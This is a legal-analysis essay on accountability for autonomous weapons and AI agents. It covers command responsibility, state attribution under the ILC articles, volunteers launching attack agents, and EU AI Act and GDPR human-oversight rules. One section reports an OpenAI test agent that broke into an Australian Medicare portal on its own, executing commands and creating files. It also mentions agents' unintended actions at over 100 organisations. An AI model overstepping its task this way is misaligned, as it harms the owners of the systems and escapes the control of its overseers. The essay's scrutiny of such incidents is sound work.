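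The analogy is also weakest for highly autonomous weapons, where the responsibility gap is widest. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that such a weapon may act too fast, or too far out of contact, for the commander to have effective control, and that she would not be liable for a weapon that pursued goals of its own. An army could then reduce its commanders' liability by buying weapons that they control less. Buchan and Tsagourias's best answer is that a reasonable commander would not send a weapon where she cannot control it or predict what it will do. This principle is sound, but it blames her for releasing the weapon and does not require treating the machine as a subordinate.

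### Using the doctrine to define control

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, leaves the criminal doctrine as it is and uses it to define meaningful human control. Miller, a US Army lawyer, starts from the fact that commanders do not control every trigger pull but still have to keep their forces within the law. A weapon is under meaningful human control, on his definition, if its design allows commanders to do three things:

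- understand what it can and cannot do, and pass this on to their forces;
- limit at least the time and place of its operation;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and makes slightly more false identifications than a human would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, she might need a list of protected sites or a human supervisor. The munitions in the radar case meet the requirement on time and place, but they meet the one on investigation only if some evidence, such as a log of the signals they matched, survives the dive.

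Miller accepts that a commander who took every reasonable precaution is not guilty when a weapon does something completely unforeseeable. He compares this to a guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. But he thinks a commander can avoid guilt on this ground only once, because she must then find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. Spadaro likewise says that a first malfunction puts both the operator and his superior on notice.

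This is fair to commanders, since it punishes them only for ignoring a danger they knew about or should have discovered. It protects civilians less well, because a commander who releases ten munitions at once may have several wrong strikes before she can investigate the first, and a learning weapon may fail in a new way each time. But the warning can come before anyone dies, as in the radar case, where it was already in the test report.

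Miller may overstate how easily a court could convict a commander who ignored such a warning. Spadaro notes that failing to take precautions in an attack breaches the law of armed conflict but is not in itself an international crime. The prosecution would still have to prove a war crime, by a subordinate or by the commander herself. After several wrong strikes, it could argue that she by then knew what would happen and was guilty as a perpetrator. Until then, military discipline is the more realistic sanction.

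### An offence of reckless deployment

A separate offence could cover a commander who knows of a serious risk but is not certain that civilians will die. The prosecution would have to prove that she

- released an autonomous weapon or ordered its release;
- was aware of a substantial risk that it would strike civilians or civilian objects; and
- had no adequate justification for running that risk, given what she knew.

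Like the offence of recruiting child soldiers, this offence concerns a person's own decision. It doesn't require a machine or a subordinate to be guilty. Legislators could make it apply from the moment the system is released, as drink-driving laws apply before any crash, and set a heavier sentence if someone dies.

The offence fits the rule against punishment without fault better than the analogy with subordinates does. Spadaro warns against a negligence standard that would make anyone "in putative control" of a weapon always liable. Her objection is strong against automatic liability, but someone who consciously endangers civilians without justification is at fault by any ordinary measure. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) rules out direct individual liability on the assumption that nobody intended the violation "or acted recklessly", which leaves room for liability when somebody did either.

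Deciding which risks are unjustified would be difficult. Judges would have to say whether a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle was acceptable for the sake of four radars. They might ask what other weapons the commander had and how much she could have narrowed the search.

A commander could also avoid liability through ignorance. If she never opens the test report, she is not aware of the risk and so is not reckless. Legislators could require her to read the results before release and make failure to do so a lesser offence. This would punish carelessness, but only about a specific duty that she could easily have performed.

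A third objection is that the offence singles out one technology. An artillery officer who knowingly put the same number of civilians at the same risk would be just as much at fault. Punishing reckless attacks with any weapon would be more consistent, and some lawyers think the word "wilfully" already allows it. Adding either rule to the Rome Statute would require an amendment, though a national parliament could adopt either rule for its own forces.

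With such an offence in force, a commander who had read about the 2 per cent error rate and still searched among 200 civilian vehicles would probably be guilty. The procurement officer who filed the report away did not release the weapon, so he would be guilty only if the law also made it an offence to withhold known faults from a weapon's users. If thorough tests had shown no such fault and the commander had limited the search to a small area and a short time, no one would be guilty of a crime, and the families of the truck's crew could seek redress only from the state.

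## When a state answers for what a machine does

The commander's state owes reparation for the deaths in the weather truck if the strike counts as the state's own conduct and breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. State responsibility can cover some harms for which no one is criminally liable, but it does this much better when an army deploys the machine than when a private company does.

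Lawyers call the step that treats conduct as the state's own *attribution*. Four of the articles matter most for machines:

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces | A commander releases loitering munitions |
| 5 | Other bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority, when they exercise it | A private prison operator with statutory powers runs an automated guard system |
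| 7 | The same organs and bodies when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions | An operator widens the search area against orders |
| 8 | Private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A hired hacker attacks a network that an intelligence service picked |

Additional Protocol I has a stricter rule for war. Article 91 makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

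### How much control over private persons?

Many disputes about attribution concern Article 8, because states sometimes act through people they can later disown. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even help with choosing targets and planning operations did not make the contras' abuses American conduct. For that, the United States would have needed *effective control* of the specific operations in which the abuses occurred. It was still responsible for what its own officials had done, including arming the rebels.

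The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this test in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. They required only *overall control* of an organised armed group. The state must help to plan or coordinate the group's military activity, not just pay and equip it, but it need not order particular acts. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or the state's approval afterwards.

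In 2007 the ICJ ruled on Bosnia's claim against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It kept effective control as the test for attributing conduct to a state. It accepted that overall control might suit classifying a conflict, but thought that test stretched state responsibility too far. Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the killings, so the court did not attribute them to Serbia. However, Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers, should have known of the danger and did nothing. The court awarded no compensation for this failure, since Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the genocide.

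Suppose that the commander's state had given the ten munitions to an organised rebel group instead of using them itself. The two tests would give different answers only in the middle case:

| What the state does | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the munitions and money | No | No |
| Also helps to plan the rebels' campaign | No | Yes |
| Also directs this particular release | Yes | Yes |

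The ICJ's test fits the wording of Article 8 better, because the article requires direction or control of the conduct itself. But the test also gives states a reason to stay out of individual operations, which autonomous weapons make easier. A state could set the target profile and leave the rebels to decide when to release the munitions. Since the ICJ held in 1986 that selecting targets was not enough, the state would probably not be responsible for the strikes, though it might still be responsible for supplying the weapons.

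### An army's own weapon

When a state's own army uses the weapon, nobody has to establish who controlled the final dive. The army is an organ of the state under Article 4, so the commander's decision to release the munitions is the state's decision.

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, sees one possible obstacle, which is that the articles assume a human being acted or failed to act. If an operator formally supervises a system but cannot influence it, Boutin argues, the operator's part may not amount to conduct. She adds that human choices always lie behind what the machine did, though developers or senior officials may have made them. In the radar case, an investigator would not have to look beyond the commander, who chose the weapon, the area and the two hours.

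Proving a breach is harder. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an automated gun that guards a military base. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to lights and audio warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires without confirmation.

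The villagers are civilians in both versions, but Pacholska finds a breach only in the second, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. In the first, the commander made an "honest and reasonable" mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaches the principle of distinction. Some think a state breaches it by attacking civilians, whatever the commander believed. Others think "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent.

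Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in practice. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was one of the few bodies ever to rule on states' responsibility for breaches of the law of armed conflict. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. If they are right, some attacks on civilians breach no rule. This gap is older than autonomous weapons, and it exists whether a sensor or a human lookout misled the commander.

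In the radar case, the state could hardly plead a reasonable mistake if the commander knew both the 2 per cent error rate and the amount of civilian traffic. It would have a better argument if only the procurement officer had received the test report. But he is also part of a state organ, so his failure to pass the report on is the state's conduct too. The truck's government could argue that a state may not rely on a commander's ignorance when another of its officials caused it. It could also object that the state bought a weapon with a known fault, since Boutin argues that states are responsible if they fail to ensure during development or purchase that a system complies with the law. Courts have little experience of combining what different officials knew about a weapon, but doing so fits a body of law that treats the state as a single actor.

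The state might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that makes compliance impossible. According to Pacholska, a simple mechanical malfunction usually qualifies, but an overlooked design failure may make the state responsible. A profile that confuses weather radars with military ones is a design failure, and the tests had revealed it before anyone launched the munitions.

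Even a claim that meets all these points might not get a hearing. The crew's families cannot sue in the ICJ, and their government can do so only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. If the claim succeeds, Boutin points out that the responsible state must offer appropriate guarantees that the breach will not happen again, in addition to any payment. That could mean correcting the profile in the whole stock of munitions.

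### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without any known instruction from a state. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as web browsers. This one belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which was testing an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine.

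The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's email to the portal's operator, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

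OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff found the message a day and a half later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, he said he had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and would investigate why government systems had not detected it.

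Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised, called the breaches accidental and supported mandatory reporting. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

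The breach does not count as American conduct, even though the United States is OpenAI's home state. OpenAI is not a state organ. Article 5 would apply only if American law had given the company public authority and the company was exercising it at the time, and testing a product is not an exercise of public authority. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon don't change this, because selling services to a government is different from exercising its powers. There is also no sign that an American official directed the test, or that the government later adopted the breach as its own, which would have made it responsible under Article 11.

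### Can Article 8 apply to software?

Article 8 covers the conduct of a "person or group of persons". Boutin notes that the Commission's work also refers to corporations and "entities", but only to mean bodies made up of human beings. An AI agent therefore does not qualify. Its actions can still be attributed to a state through the company that uses it, because a company is a legal person and a court can treat the agent as the company's tool, just as it would treat a program that an employee runs. The court would then ask whether the state directed or controlled what the company did.

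Autonomy creates a different difficulty, because an agent can break the law without being told to. Suppose an intelligence service had asked a company to collect foreign health statistics, and the company gave the task to an agent that broke into a portal without any instruction from the government. If a government employee had run the agent, the lack of an instruction would be no defence, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their orders. But Article 7 does not cover private persons who act for a state under Article 8, and for them the Commission's commentary distinguishes acts incidental to the mission from acts that clearly went beyond it. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions does not assume the risk that private persons will carry them out unlawfully.

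Agents make this problem more common because their users often specify a goal and leave the method open. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomy doesn't change how Article 4 or Article 8 applies, because neither depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. They are right about Article 4, but Article 8 can depend on what the state told people to do, and a state that specified only a goal has room to deny responsibility for the method. A court could reasonably answer that a state accepts break-ins as part of the mission when it orders results from a system known to break into computers. After the disclosures of 2026, governments can hardly claim they didn't know about that risk.

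Even an American order to enter the Medicare portal might not have breached international law. States disagree about whether entering another government's computers without causing damage violates its sovereignty, and no general rule of international law prohibits spying.

### What the home state owes

A state can also be responsible for its own careless failure to stop private persons from harming others. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines, based on evidence such as the close watch it kept on the channel. The court did not presume this knowledge simply because the waters were Albanian.

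Due diligence requires reasonable efforts, not success, so it depends on what the home state knew and could do. Nothing suggests that the American government knew about the Medicare breach on 18 June, and OpenAI found it only when reviewing past tests. OpenAI began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American AI platform, in July, too late for that attack to have served as a warning in June.

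The harm was also slight. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, would apply the duty of due diligence only to operations with serious adverse consequences. Britain and Israel doubt that states have accepted any such binding duty specific to cyberspace. On the known facts, the United States probably did not breach any obligation.

A similar but more harmful break-in would now be harder to excuse, because the American government has had warning from several incidents. Reasonable measures might include requiring companies to isolate agents during tests, keep logs and report break-ins within days. The government could then alert the country concerned. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it, a delay that a reporting deadline could prevent. But the Tallinn experts did not think that states must monitor networks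 for operations they know nothing about, so a general duty to inspect every company's tests would go beyond their view of the law.

Australia can act before international law settles this. It has set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone committed a crime and whether its laws are fit for AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is also considering mandatory incident reports. Whether the company owes victims compensation is a separate matter of civil law.

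### Making states pay without proof of fault

In *War Torts*, Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay compensation. A state found to have committed a war tort would have to pay even if no individual was at fault, whereas a conviction for a war crime condemns an individual. This suits the radar case well because the state chose the munitions and benefits from using them, and having to pay for each wrong strike would give it a reason to read its test reports.

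The war torts proposal would make states strictly liable only for violations, so if an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the law, the proposal would not cover it. To cover such mistakes, states would have to agree to pay whenever an autonomous weapon hits a civilian object, whatever the commander believed. They sometimes pay for such harm already, but often without admitting a legal duty, and they have not accepted strict liability. War torts would also not cover Australia's Medicare breach, which had nothing to do with an armed conflict.

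Pacholska suggests another extension for future weapons that could change their own rules of operation. Lawyers could treat such a weapon as an "agent" of the state, whose conduct would count as the state's under Article 4. She thinks it would be unfair to make the state's responsibility depend on wrongdoing by a commander who used a properly tested weapon in the conditions it was tested for. In 1949 the ICJ defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the UN acts, and Pacholska sees no reason the definition could not include objects.

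This would remove the need to find a human act, but a claimant would still have to prove a breach. If the rule depends on whether someone made an honest and reasonable mistake, a court would have to decide what the machine reasonably believed, and a machine has no beliefs of the kind the rule assumes. There is also an easier way to meet her concern for the commander. A state can be in breach even if no one prosecutes the officer, whom a criminal court could convict only with proof of a guilty mind.

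### Attribution based on deployment

Nayak and colleagues would base state responsibility on the decision to deploy. Under their draft treaty text, a state would be responsible for harm that an autonomous cyber weapon causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human chose the target. For a weapon that an army fields, this mostly restates Article 4. But the text requires only harm, not a breach, which brings it close to strict liability. It is narrower than existing law in one respect, because it excludes harm outside the authorisation, whereas Article 7 makes a state responsible even when its officials exceed their authority.

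The state could escape by proving that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed parameters and that the weapon had scored high enough for human control when the state deployed it. The score is a weighted sum:

MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The letters are ratings from 0 to 1 of how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict the targets and override the weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon's actions afterwards. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, scores 0.44. A hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, still below the 0.98 threshold for an attack on wholly civilian targets. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights for illustration, so a court could not fairly use them to decide a claim. The exception also fits the rule poorly, because harm within the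 authorisation will seldom come from an action outside the programmed parameters.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, divide attribution into three levels:

- *Technical:* forensic evidence shows which state's system acted.
- *Operational:* a record shows which unit or commander configured and activated it.
- *Command:* the commander who authorised it meets the test for command responsibility.

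A finding at one level does not establish the others. The NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. Malik and colleagues consider the technical evidence against Russia sufficient, but no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

Separating the levels helps investigators see which evidence they lack, but it should not become a legal test for state responsibility. Once a claimant proves that an organ of the state carried out the operation, Article 4 applies even if nobody can name the unit. Requiring an authorisation record would reward states for keeping such records secret. The command level uses the criminal standard for individual commanders, which a claim against a state does not have to meet. In the Medicare case, the technical evidence is unusually good because OpenAI admitted what its agent did, but that evidence leads to a company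 rather than a state.

Malik and colleagues add a fourth, non-legal level, under which a government would notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined six such bodies in democratic countries and found that at most one could lawfully receive this notice today. The proposal would let some legislators question a deployment soon after its approval, but it would not give foreign victims a claim.

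### Civilians who launch AI agents

States at war also get help from volunteers whom they may not control. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called on people to join the "IT Army", whose Telegram channel gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. The channel's administrators post targets for subscribers to attack. If the administrators act for the Ukrainian state, Ukraine may be responsible under Article 8 for attacks on those targets. Either way, Russia needs to know whether it may lawfully attack the volunteers.

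Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if, among other conditions, it causes the harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does. Laying a mine meets this test, but paying for one does not.

Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI agents make this test harder to apply. They compare three volunteers. The first drafts attack code with an AI model's help and runs it by hand, and the second approves every step an agent proposes. Both participate directly in hostilities. The third gives a group of agents the goal of finding and exploiting weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, sets some parameters and leaves. Over the following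 hours or days, the agents choose the weaknesses, write the attack code and decide when to use it.

Saito and colleagues conclude that the third volunteer's act is many causal steps away from the harm. It is also not part of a joint operation, because no other human takes part and nobody had worked out the details at launch. The volunteer would therefore keep a civilian's protection, as a weapons researcher would, despite having deliberately launched an attack on a military target. Mines and computer worms also act after people have left, but Saito and colleagues think these carry out decisions that someone built in beforehand.

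To make this difference measurable, Saito and colleagues grade how much the human fixed in advance:

| Level | What the human specifies | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing of substance |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A scope or class of targets | Targets within it, and the method |
| 5 | An objective | Targets, method and execution |

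They propose that companies hosting agents log the level of each deployment, but concede that volunteers who run agents on their own computers would leave no such record.

The argument is less convincing for the third volunteer than for someone who gives vaguer instructions. Saito and colleagues place the case at level 5, but the volunteer names the organisation whose network the agents should attack. That resembles level 4, which they think existing law can still handle. The ICRC's guidance also accepts that computer attacks can be direct participation even when the harm is distant in time or place. A military lawyer could therefore reasonably treat launching agents at a named military network as one causal step.

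A volunteer who asks agents only to slow down Russian supplies is harder to classify. Treating that request as direct participation in hostilities would recognise its hostile purpose, but it would also let an enemy attack people for typing a sentence at home. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they participate. The volunteer might therefore regain it once the agents were running, and killing the volunteer at that point would not stop the agents.

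## Human oversight in civilian AI law

The European Union has written a duty of human control over civilian software into binding law, which states have not done for weapons. The AI Act of 2024 calls this duty *human oversight* and requires that people be able to understand, monitor, override or stop a system. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that software makes alone. Courts and inspectors can apply the wording of these laws, but they still have to work out whether the person in the process has any real control.

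### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who keeps a public benefit. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, mainly binds providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, and the measures must suit its risks, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

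| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | How much understanding is enough |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes what the overseer does |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Whether the output must come with reasons |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How often anyone should be expected to do so |
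| 4(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | What counts as safe when people depend on the service |

Items (a) and (c) concern knowledge, while (d) and (e) concern power. A system can comply with all five even if nobody ever overrides it, because Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person review each output.

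Item (b) is unusual because it turns a finding from psychology into a legal duty. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles in an hour, which may matter more. Warnings are also a weak remedy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to consult software that predicts reoffending if the report carries warnings about its limits, but Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment that found such warnings had only limited effects.

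Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 30 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. The second check adds much less if the same blurred photograph misleads them both. The Act also allows EU or national law to drop the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

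### The people who do the overseeing

Under *Article 26*, also in the Commission's text, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a junior clerk may know that the software is wrong but be unable to reverse its decision. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for oversight, though the article does not specify this.

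Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the Act requires a system to be registered in the EU's database, a public authority may not use it unless it is registered there.

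Companies can easily substitute documents for oversight. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked about Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart identifies the overseer, but an inspector would also need to know what training that person has had and whether anyone has ever reversed one of the system's outputs.

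### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and delayed them. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers all the high-risk requirements, including both articles on oversight.

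The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The munitions in the radar case are therefore outside it. If a police force later uses an army's image-recognition software, that civilian use falls within the Act.

South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, so its oversight duty took effect first. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, lending and public services, must provide for human management and supervision. The statute is much less specific than Article 14 about what the supervisor must be able to do. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The Act, too, excludes defence.

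### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

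Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". If any human involvement took a decision outside the rule, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring oversight to be more than a "token gesture", in guidance quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator similarly asks whether someone has "rubber-stamped" the output.

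The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. Britain has since included the test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". However, the Act also permits more automated decisions than before.

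### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against the company, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

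In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies under three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, including *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Producing the score met this condition.
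3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

The main reason was to prevent a gap between two organisations. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score was calculated. This reasoning also explains why having a bank clerk sign every refusal may not help. If the score settles the matter in practice, the decision was made earlier, without human involvement.

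Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judgment treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. A lender that often approves people with low scores might fall outside the rule. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a percentage alone would be hard to interpret, since a reviewer may agree with nearly every output because the software is nearly always right. To tell careful agreement from habit, a court would need to know what the reviewer looked at and whether the reviewer agreed less often when the software was wrong.

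In February 2025 the same court went further on explanations, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

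### A benefit-fraud case

Suppose an agency in an EU country pays a housing benefit to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are cheating. Software from a private vendor compares their declared income with wage and bank records and gives each person a fraud score. It flags 80 per cent of the cheats and 2 per cent of everyone else. That makes 800 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones, so 71 per cent of the flagged people are innocent, even though the software classifies 97.8 per cent of all recipients correctly.

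For each flag, the software drafts a letter stopping the benefit, and a caseworker must click "confirm" or "reject". In the first month, three caseworkers with 140 hours each review 2,780 letters, which gives them about nine minutes per file. They see the score but not the reasons for it, and they confirm 2,700 of the letters. One goes to Marta, a cleaner whose employer recorded the same month's wages twice.

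Stopping the benefit clearly has legal effects under Article 22. A court could find that the review was a token gesture, although the agency would say that a caseworker made the decision. The caseworkers had neither the reasons nor the records. They confirmed 97 per cent of the flags when at most 29 per cent were right, which is strong evidence against the agency. At least 1,900 innocent people lost their benefit. The court could also follow SCHUFA and treat the vendor's score as the decision.

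The agency would then need an exception. Marta has no ordinary contract with it, and consent from someone who needs the money to pay rent is hardly free, so the exception would have to come from national law. Article 22 does not rule such software out, because the GDPR's preamble expressly mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. According to the CJEU, however, that law must require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let Marta obtain human intervention, give her side and challenge the result. Under such a law, software could lawfully stop the benefit first and a person could review the decision only after she complained, when she might already be behind with the rent.

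From December 2027, the AI Act would add duties that apply whether or not the decision was solely automated. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. If a listed system profiles people, the vendor could not claim an exemption on the ground that the software only prepares a human decision.

| Provision | What vendor and agency provide | Likely result |
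|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a), understanding | A manual that says "97.8% accurate" | Inadequate, since it hides that most flags are wrong |
| 14(4)(b), automation bias | A warning on the login screen | Perhaps enough on paper |
| 14(4)(c), interpretation | A score without reasons | Inadequate, since nobody can spot the duplicated wages |
| 14(4)(d), override | A "reject" button that requires a written justification, while "confirm" does not | The power exists, but using it costs time |
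| 14(4)(e), stop | A switch that leaves existing payments running | Adequate |
| 26(2), competent overseers | Half a day's training and nine minutes per file | Doubtful |
| 26(5), monitoring | Nobody compares successful appeals with the flags | Inadequate |

The AI Act would cover more of the problems in this case than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it directly addresses the missing reasons and the missing monitoring. But the agency could fix most of the problems in the table and still give caseworkers nine minutes for each file.

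### What is the human there to do?

Legislators should have decided what the caseworker was for before adding one. Crootof and colleagues blame poor rules on what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that software is rigid and people are flexible, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. But each changes how the other works, so the combination may have the weaknesses of both. For example, people who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill for it.

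Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person in the loop may have. Several would make quite different demands on the agency:

- To *correct* errors, the caseworker needs time, reasons and access to the wage records.
- To protect Marta's *dignity*, someone has to listen to her, even if the result stays the same.
- To *justify* the decision, someone has to give reasons that a court can examine.
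- To add *friction*, the caseworker only has to slow the process down.
- To provide *accountability*, a name on the letter may be enough.

The remaining roles are keeping the system resilient when it fails, standing in for human values, linking the system to its users, and preserving a job, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. Article 14 says that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That suggests a corrective role, but the five items would fit several other roles too. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. They take the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models for regulating the whole system of people and machines.

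### Does oversight legitimise bad software?

Green's objection is more serious because it suggests that oversight rules can leave people worse off. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". He finds that people mostly cannot do the overseeing that the policies require, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. He also finds that because the policies are written as if people could, they make it acceptable to adopt software that would otherwise look too faulty to use.

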